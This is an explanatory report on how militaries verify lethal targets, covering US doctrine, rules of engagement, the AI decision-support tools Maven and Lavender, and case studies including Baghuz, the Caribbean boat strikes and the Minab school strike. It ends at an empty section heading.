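# Human verification failures in lethal targeting and the records used to review them

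## How a strike is approved and what the human check is for

Target verification means checking, before an attack, that a person or object is what the attacker believes it to be and that the law permits the attack. In the US armed forces, whose targeting doctrine is public, a commander or someone acting on a commander's authority approves each strike. Approving a strike is separate from verifying its target, and different people often do the two, sometimes a long time apart. Inquiries into strikes that killed civilians still find cases in which nobody verified the target. When a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, officers had reportedly taken the coordinates from outdated records without checking them against current imagery, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

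### From database entry to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance, staff develop and rank targets, and planners match weapons to them. The commander then decides, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The phases can overlap. Most checks on what a target is take place while staff develop it.

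Suppose an analyst believes that a warehouse holds missiles. The warehouse may already have an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database, the Defense Department's central store of intelligence on foreign forces and installations. The analyst opens an electronic folder for the intelligence about the building, the plans for attacking it and any legal restrictions. The warehouse is now a nomination, a target that someone proposes for approval. Automatic queries to the database fill in part of the folder, and the database continuously copies its contents between hundreds of sites. Both processes copy errors along with correct entries.

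The commander can then ask the intelligence agencies whether the building really is what the folder describes. This optional step is called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use alongside the military one, since vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave less attention for the risky ones. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. Limiting vetting this way is sensible, but it depends on somebody already suspecting that a target might be something else, and nobody has a reason to ask about an old entry that looks settled.

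Next, a board or similar body validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use weapons. Staff also consult the no-strike list, which names protected places such as schools and hospitals. Both steps rely on recorded descriptions of the site. If the warehouse became a clinic three years ago and nobody recorded the change, the board can apply the law correctly to the missile store described in its records and still validate the clinic as a target. The clinic will also be missing from the no-strike list.

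The Joint Chiefs want military lawyers immediately available at every level of command, but Just Security points out that lawyers too will miss an outdated classification if their review starts from it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026).

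Planners then choose a weapon and an aimpoint, and trained staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian property. If the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs do not want the decision to rest on numbers alone. But staff prepare the estimate on the assumption that the target has been identified correctly. If they wrongly believe a building is an unoccupied depot, they will forecast few civilian deaths, and the strike may not go to senior officials for review.

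The commander receives a ranked list of targets with a briefing. The target folders are too long for a briefing, so staff condense each into a summary. The commander approves the list, rejects it or changes it. Units then receive their orders and plan the mission. During execution, they are supposed to confirm that the target is where the plan places it and that the earlier decisions still hold. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts estimate the damage to the target, how well the weapon worked and what else it hit, and they recommend whether to strike again.

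### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

The warehouse is a planned target, so staff have hours or days, often much longer, to work on it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Crews and headquarters then follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Positive identification, the required level of certainty that a proposed target is lawful, belongs to the "fix" step. The "target" step includes validation, the legal check and the collateral damage estimate, all done minutes before the attack if the launcher is about to disappear. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, it can complete nearly the whole sequence with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

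The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in planned and dynamic strikes but accept less detail in dynamic ones. For the most urgent targets, a commander may also accept a higher risk in advance. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) relays an assessment of the 2003 war in Iraq, which found that the process for estimating collateral damage usually worked rather well for targets planned beforehand, but that there was no time to make precise enough estimates for emerging targets.

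Planned strikes carry their own risk, because a planner may rely on a judgement that somebody made years earlier, whereas a crew following a launcher at least sees what it is about to hit. Some strikes combine the two, since staff can prepare a target in advance and decide on the day when to strike it. The Joint Chiefs advise giving intelligence agencies another chance to raise their concerns when considerable time has passed since validation.

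### The legal duty to verify

The duty behind these procedures is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and not specially protected. The United States is not among the treaty's 174 parties, but lawyers widely regard the duty as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. In 2023 the Pentagon added to its own guidance a section on feasible precautions to verify targets and a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

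The duty concerns conduct rather than results, so an attacker who looked carefully and was still mistaken has not necessarily breached it. On Quéguiner's reading, bombing on mere suspicion does breach the duty. An attacker in doubt must first get more information, using the most effective means reasonably available, although no state has to own advanced sensors. If time passes between the plan and the attack, someone must update the information.

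It is less clear how far a commander may trust the intelligence services. Quéguiner holds the services responsible for unreliable information and does not expect commanders to know a distant target personally. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele stresses that commanders must still assess the reliability of the information and of any AI system that processed it. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they conflict in a busy headquarters, where assessing reliability means reopening work that another agency has marked as finished.

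Failing to take precautions violates the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) explains that gross failures to verify can, however, be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor would have to prove.

Most of the argument is over which precautions count as "feasible". William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, reviewed the revised US manual in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The manual defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, so soldiers under fire can take fewer precautions than the planners of a future raid. The definition sets no minimum number of sources, maximum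 age for a satellite image, or standard of proof, though rules of engagement often specify a required level of certainty.

Boothby disputes the manual's view that measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (assigning people to attack a conclusion), are precautions beyond what the law demands. He argues that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and that these measures reduce it, using them is surely part of doing everything feasible. If he is right, the legal duty expands as forces learn more about why checks fail.

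According to another essay in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. A force that can get last week's satellite image has little excuse for relying on one from ten years ago. But in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) worry that once fast, automated targeting becomes normal, commanders may come to regard only the checks that fit its pace as feasible. In its 2023 announcement, the Pentagon said that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". That seems reasonable for a launcher about to fire. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the urgency usually comes from the attacker's own schedule. Surprise can be a sound military reason for that schedule, but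 it does not explain why nobody checked the building in the preceding months.

### Decision-support systems and the person who approves

A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. The same image-recognition program could be part of either, so the distinction depends on how a force uses the software and on whether a person or the system makes the final decision to attack.

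In that last step, a person "in the loop" must approve each strike before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that will attack unless the person stops it. Some warships have defensive guns that can work this second way, because the crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. For systems that react faster than people can, Boothby provisionally places the duty of good faith on those who buy, test, install, activate and monitor them.

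The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds with the Pentagon. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts can confirm or reject the labels. A user can then compare available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, accept a ranked recommendation, order the strike and watch the result in one program. Large language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and can suggest courses of action. This description comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With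 Focus on Maven* (2026).

A person still approves the strikes, but the sources disagree about whether that person still verifies the targets. The CSIS analysts hold that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. They report that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. These figures measure output and staffing, not how many of the targets were wrong.

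Woodcock and Dorsey argue that such systems keep people in place but reduce them to approving what appears on the screen. They say the delays that the software removes also gave people time to doubt a target. Automation could, however, free hours for checking. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project behind Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a headquarters can also use those hours to work on more targets. The Joint Chiefs recognised part of the danger in 2018, when they warned staff against relying on automation for expertise, while also urging commanders to automate targeting where possible.

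### Four ways a check can fail

A check can fail for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more careful staff cannot fix a rule that permits guesswork, and a stricter rule does little when everyone trusts a false record. Several of these failures may occur in one strike.

- The standard is too low, so that a person can follow the procedure and still know too little. In Iraq in 2003, US forces reportedly attacked buildings where they believed a senior figure to be, without firm knowledge of that person's identity, a practice that Quéguiner found difficult to reconcile with the law.
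- The information is wrong. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map, as Just Security recalls.
- The information is right and the person misreads it. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a climbing airliner that they took for an attacking fighter.
- The person defers to the machine, a result of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In 2003 a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the battery's computer had wrongly classified as an incoming missile.

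## How much proof rules of engagement demand

Rules of engagement specify in advance how much an attacker must know before firing, who may approve the strike, and at what number of expected civilian deaths the strike must be referred to a more senior official.

When rules of engagement demand more proof, a lawful target may leave or troops may remain under fire while staff gather it. Looser rules let attackers act sooner but lead to more people being killed by mistake. Just Security reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth argued for looser rules in September 2025, telling military leaders that US forces would have "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" in place of "stupid rules of engagement". When Hegseth repeated the complaint during the war with Iran in March 2026, Human Rights Watch replied that rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war. But the law fixes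 no level of certainty, so a president or defence secretary can change how much checking a strike gets without any change in the law.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

An attacker who plans to kill a suspected militant can go wrong in three ways. The suspect may be a civilian. The suspect may be a militant but not be at the place under attack. Or the attacker may not have noticed other people nearby.

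In May 2013 the Obama administration issued a policy for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities that required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. President Trump's 2017 replacement reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" but kept near certainty for civilians, according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*. The published text, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), confirms the standard for civilians, but the standard for the target's presence is redacted. Just Security also lists an implicit precondition that the person is a terrorist, with no stated level of certainty.

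When the target is a person, the two standards are compatible only if "civilians" means bystanders. Suppose an analyst is reasonably certain that the driver of a car is a known bomb-maker. If the analyst is wrong, the driver may well be a civilian, so the analyst cannot be nearly certain that the strike will kill no civilians. If "civilians" means only bystanders, the stricter standard protects people around the target, but only the looser one protects a driver mistaken for the bomb-maker.

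The published text puts no percentage on either phrase. Sentinel Colorado quoted Price, an Obama administration spokesman, calling near certainty the "highest standard we can set". Just Security noted in 2022 that a strike on a senior figure in Somalia under a near-certainty standard reportedly caused an unanticipated casualty. The standard describes how sure the attacker is after checking, and an attacker who relies on an outdated record can be very sure and still be wrong. It never guaranteed a result, so one such case does not discredit it.

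### The US rules in force now

On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2022 policy and brought back the one from 2017. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that the 2017 policy has since been the framework for US "direct action", meaning operations to kill or capture terrorist targets. Strikes under it therefore require near certainty that no civilian will be hurt and, if the accounts of the censored passage are right, reasonable certainty that the target is there.

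Lower-ranking commanders can now approve strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reports that Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 letting commanders attack suspected militants without case-by-case approval from Washington. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* adds that they may also target people below a terrorist group's senior leadership. The 2017 policy already allowed officials in Washington to approve a campaign instead of individual strikes. An agency submits a proposal that names the set of targets, the supporting intelligence, the expected pace of strikes and the level at which officers may approve them. The president must approve any terrorist group new to the list. Lower-level officers can then decide whether a particular person belongs to the approved set.

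Agencies may propose variations from the policy's standards, and the president may authorise action that is inconsistent with it. A footnote excludes lethal action to defend a US unit or foreign partner forces. Because the policy concerns terrorist targets, it does not show how certain commanders had to be in the 2026 war against Iran, a state. Other US rules have often required reasonable certainty for positive identification.

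A limit on expected civilian deaths mainly determines who must approve a strike. Suppose a commander may approve strikes that staff expect to kill up to five civilians. If the limit rises to ten, the commander can approve a strike expected to kill eight without sending it to a higher level, so fewer people will examine it beforehand. An estimate under the limit does not make a strike lawful, because the attacker must still weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage of that particular attack. But staff in a busy headquarters may come to treat the limit as the number of civilian deaths they are allowed to cause.

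### How a self-defence claim shortens the check

Troops under fire cannot wait for a board to validate a target, so rules of engagement let commanders act quickly to defend their own or allied units. The commander has to establish a hostile act or hostile intent, meaning that somebody is attacking or about to attack. This takes much less time than finding out who the people are, what group they belong to and who lives nearby. The information may come largely from the troops asking for help. These troops know somebody is shooting at them but may be unable to see people sheltering behind the shooter.

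Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell in the war against Islamic State in Syria, reportedly used this exception routinely. Officials told The New York Times, in an account relayed by Stars and Stripes (2021), that the cell improperly claimed self-defence on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting, and so avoided the checks for planned strikes. The Week's *NYT: Secret anti-ISIS strike cell* explains that the highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty from Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, could order a strike, and that this was often a sergeant first class. By 2018 about 80 per cent of strikes in Syria were labelled self-defence, a figure that NationofChange's *Talon Anvil, Task Force 9 and the terrible cost* (2021) repeats.

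America's Syrian partners were fighting Islamic State on the ground and often needed air support, so that share does not prove abuse. The reactions of people who worked with the cell are better evidence. Some pilots refused to bomb targets they found questionable, Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell, and senior CIA officials complained to its superiors. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2018 Defense Department report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated and reached ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. The two wars differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from shortened vetting.

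The best-documented strike of this kind was near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, on 18 March 2019. The Times found that the Talon Anvil cell was responsible, according to Annie Shiel in the magazine Inkstick. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin later ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, whose published summary describes events quite differently from the reporting on Talon Anvil. According to the summary, Islamic State fighters counterattacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led partner of the United States, which asked for air support. The US ground force commander confirmed a hostile act or intent, "repeatedly received confirmation" that no civilians were in the strike areas, and authorised the attack. The commander did not know that civilians were within the blast radius. The US Army summary concludes that nobody violated the rules of engagement or the law of war.

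On this account, the emergency was real but the information was wrong. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that the inquiry blamed the Syrian partner for relaying faulty information. Garrett's report, quoted in The Washington Times (2022), found that the commander had relied on incomplete and inaccurate data "through no fault of his own" and rejected the claim of a cover-up. These findings concern a single strike, so they do not resolve the allegation that the cell habitually used the self-defence label for attacks that were not urgent. They do show that asking for confirmation three times may add little to asking once if every assurance comes from the same partner on the ground.

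The Pentagon's review also counted 52 enemies killed, 51 of them adult men, along with four civilians killed and 15 wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch objected that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that most of the dead were fighters and had apparently counted every adult man as a combatant. The full review is classified, so outsiders cannot test the objection. If the objection is correct, the figures cannot show whether the strike hit the right people, because the Pentagon would have counted any man killed by mistake as an enemy.

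### The boat strikes: identifying a vessel or its crew

The dispute over the US campaign against suspected drug boats is more about what the attacker must be certain of than how certain it must be. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked small vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. They had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes by October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that another strike on 30 November killed six.

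After the first strike, President Trump announced that the military had hit "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, CNN reported. But Pentagon officials later told Congress that they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels", according to Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a briefing in October 2025 (The Intercept, 2025). Jacobs said they needed only to "prove a connection" to one of the gangs on the administration's list (The Week, *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*). Seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing.

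The administration's defence focuses on the boats. In each case, a White House official said, the intelligence agencies had assessed that the boat was affiliated with a designated terrorist organisation that was trafficking drugs at the time, according to MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes*. The campaign uses a "reasonable certainty" standard, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University. But an official could be reasonably certain that a boat has ties to a gang and still know nothing about a particular deckhand.

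The White House also justifies the campaign as self-defence, but in a different sense from Talon Anvil's. A unit defends itself against people who are attacking it. The White House's 2026 report to Congress instead cites a state's right to defend itself, arguing that the traffickers have poisoned countless Americans and threaten national security. That right can be a reason to start using force, but it does not establish which boat, or which person on it, is a lawful target.

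The administration relies on a secret opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to justify the strikes. Officials familiar with the opinion told The Intercept that it treats the drugs as the military objective because their sale brings in revenue for the groups. Any civilians on board then count as collateral damage, and their deaths are lawful if they are proportionate to the military advantage of destroying the cargo. This would explain why nobody had to identify the crew, but it would also make the cargo the main thing to verify. Yet Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, has said that officials did not name the presence of drugs as a targeting criterion in briefings to Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. If Kaine is right, the attackers needed only a gang connection to strike and did not have to confirm the cargo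 on which the legal theory depended. Common Dreams also reports that some of the dead were fishermen or others with little or no involvement in trafficking.

Admiral Bradley used the same reasoning to defend a second strike he ordered on 2 September 2025, which killed two survivors of the first. According to Lawfare, he testified that part of the boat was still afloat and still held cocaine, and that the survivors could hypothetically have reached safety and gone back to trafficking. The White House called the second strike self-defence. Some legal scholars say it would have been illegal in any circumstances, according to AP's *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026).

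Many critics reject the argument regardless of what the cargo was. Brian Finucane, a former State Department legal adviser, told MS NOW that some of the gangs are not capable of being in an armed conflict with the United States. If there is no armed conflict, better identification would not make the strikes lawful, because outside war a state may not kill suspected smugglers simply for smuggling.

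The opinion, dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, was still classified in late November 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*. In a lawsuit over its release, Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon has treated the document as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes", as quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). In October the judge gave the government 14 days to tell the court, in confidence, who had consulted the opinion and why, according to Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). Until the text is released, nobody outside the government can compare the strikes with the rules that supposedly govern them.

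### Lavender and Israel's rules in Gaza

The most widely discussed case of software in targeting also concerns what commanders were willing to accept. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with such systems, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

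According to anonymous officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics the person shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the program included some civil defence workers, whose jobs are civilian. Fortune (2024), which summarised these details, said it could not verify the officers' claims.

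Someone has to choose the score above which a person goes on the target list, and a lower threshold produces a longer list with more doubtful cases. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

Early in the war, the army nevertheless gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. An extract in Longreads (2024) recounts that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. That check can catch a woman whom the program has marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer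 who described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Two other programs reportedly worked alongside Lavender. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and facilities to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families, according to The Conversation. Bombing a suspect at home endangers everyone else in the house, so a low limit on civilian deaths would have ruled out many of these strikes or sent them to senior officers. According to Abraham's sources, the limit for a junior Hamas operative was 15 to 20 civilians. The army could therefore bomb a family home to kill one low-ranking suspect, based on a list it knew was wrong about one time in ten.

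The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the press that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It said its analysts use various tools to gather and analyse intelligence, and it dismissed some of the claims as baseless and others as a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that ranks people can serve as a target list if officers use it as one. The more important question, which only the army's own records could settle, is what an officer had to establish between finding a name in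 Lavender and approving a strike.

Later accounts have moved the blame from the software towards the commanders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders accepted, that is, to Israel's rules of engagement. In *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, published in +972 itself, Goodfriend (2024) had already stressed the role of human decisions.

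The footnote is weak evidence against first-hand testimony about the 20 seconds, and practice may have differed between units and over time. The accounts differ less about responsibility than they appear to. In Abraham's report, too, the army approved the lists wholesale, dropped the requirement to examine the underlying intelligence and set the limit on civilian deaths. These rules would matter even if the checks took longer than 20 seconds, because an officer with an hour for a check would still have little reason to investigate what the rules treat as settled.

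### When a strike follows the rules and kills the wrong people

A compliance review compares what people did with what the rules required. At Baghuz, the rules required a hostile act before the commander could strike, and the commander had repeated assurances that no civilians were present. If the published summary is accurate, Garrett's finding that the commander broke no rule is probably correct. The review did find procedural mistakes made after the strike, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody (AP, 2022). Shiel sees the finding of no wrongdoing as itself a sign of systemic shortcomings in how the US military prevents and investigates civilian harm.

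A finding that no one broke the rules is still useful, because punishing an officer for relying on information the rules allowed would be unfair and would not change the rules for the next strike. But the finding clears only the people who applied the rules. Those who wrote them have to answer whether the rules required enough proof, and a reviewer whose task is to look for violations has no reason to raise that question.

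The official review of the boat strikes has a similar limit. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the military had followed the six phases of its targeting process, but said the office would not examine whether the strikes were legal. Evaluators could find that staff developed, approved and assessed every target in the proper order, but if the procedure never required anyone to identify the people on board, that finding would be little evidence of who they were.

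The 2017 counterterrorism policy requires agencies to analyse each operation independently afterwards, partly so that they can answer claims of civilian casualties. Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, they must report whether it achieved its objectives and what collateral damage it caused. The uncensored reporting requirements do not include whether the intended target was a terrorist. An operation that killed a misidentified person could therefore be reported as a success with no collateral damage.

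To judge the rule itself, a reviewer would need to know how often strikes under it killed the wrong person. According to Abraham, the Israeli army had an estimate of Lavender's error rate and accepted it. The US military cannot calculate a comparable figure for the boat strikes because it does not know who many of the dead were.

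## Outdated records and bypassed warnings in the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the compound. The records that US officers used to choose targets still listed the school as a military facility.

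A Pentagon investigation has looked into how this happened, but most of what the public knows about its findings comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. The officials chose what to disclose, and people in an organisation under investigation have reasons to stress other people's mistakes, so some details may change if the Pentagon publishes the full report.

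### The attack and the number of dead

The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker with two sons at the school, told the newspaper he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children. He was waiting outside the front door when a missile hit the building, and he heard two more blasts within seconds. Both boys, aged 7 and 8, died. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview. The Iranian Red Crescent described two attacks on the school 40 minutes apart, according to Anadolu Agency's *CNN* (2026), which would fit both the governor's time and Karyanipak's.

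Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. Livingstone (2026) had counted one in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Iran's embassy in South Africa has accused a US warship of launching Tomahawks three times, according to NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026). Missiles also hit several buildings on the neighbouring base, so witnesses could have heard more explosions than there were hits on the school.

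The reported death tolls also differ. Iranian state media first reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, 182 people in all, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In November the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV gave a total of 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The figure 168 has therefore been reported both as the number of children killed and as the total. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's September account has more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. These later counts differ on the total but roughly agree on the number of children.

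### A school listed as a naval facility

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the IRGC compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, CNN reported. The Washington Post dated the wall to 2015, and Google Earth has shown an outdoor play area since 2017. A 2018 image described by the Los Angeles Times shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. In an image from December 2025, two months before the attack, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard. The school also had a public website.

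The IRGC kept some links with the area. Its commander-in-chief cut the ribbon at a neighbouring clinic in 2025, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the Post reported that the school may still have been affiliated with the IRGC's navy. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). But experts told the Post that being next to a base, or even inside one, does not make a school a lawful target. An affiliation with the IRGC would not make the pupils combatants either.

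At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change. While examining possible targets in Iran in 2019, the analyst recorded remarks about modifications at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story. The remarks were in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, and they never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The two reports probably describe the same episode, although Bloomberg's sources do not say whether the written remarks used the word "school".

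Centcom officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to people The New York Times (2026) interviewed about the preliminary findings. The newspaper also reported that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence, the pitch and the play markings were already there. If the dates are right, a newer photograph would have helped, but so would a careful look at the old one by someone willing to doubt the label.

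In March, people familiar with the strike gave different accounts of how the building had been labeled on the target list. One told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Accounts from the later investigation describe the entry as an IRGC naval facility.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The entry was one of thousands in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates by hand. Each location has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either Centcom's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for the school. The same person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Centcom.

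An analyst who sees a change in a satellite image does not always record it in MIDB. People familiar with the platforms told the Los Angeles Times that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB. Someone has to copy the observation into MIDB, and in the Minab case nobody did. MIDB is also the national database for target lists and no-strike lists, so one mistaken entry can corrupt both.

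Intelligence officials knew that entries became outdated. In the mid-2010s, data on places that had been low priorities, such as Syria, was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the agencies set out to update several thousand outdated target records there. They collected new satellite imagery and other intelligence, and the most important updates took more than a year. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies" and being "unable to meet current needs".

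The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the full changeover is years behind schedule. A non-public targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, two months after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. In it, the Pentagon acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting. The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about MIDB's deficiencies, the delay or the school. A spokesperson said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the combatant commands.

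Finishing MARS would not by itself have corrected the Minab entry. According to SAN, which summarised CNN's reporting, the old intelligence behind the strikes came from both databases. An outdated description imported into a new system stays outdated until somebody looks at the site again. Automation could help by comparing entries with recent images and alerting an analyst when they disagree, but only if enough analysts are available to handle the alerts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people for these jobs.

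### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

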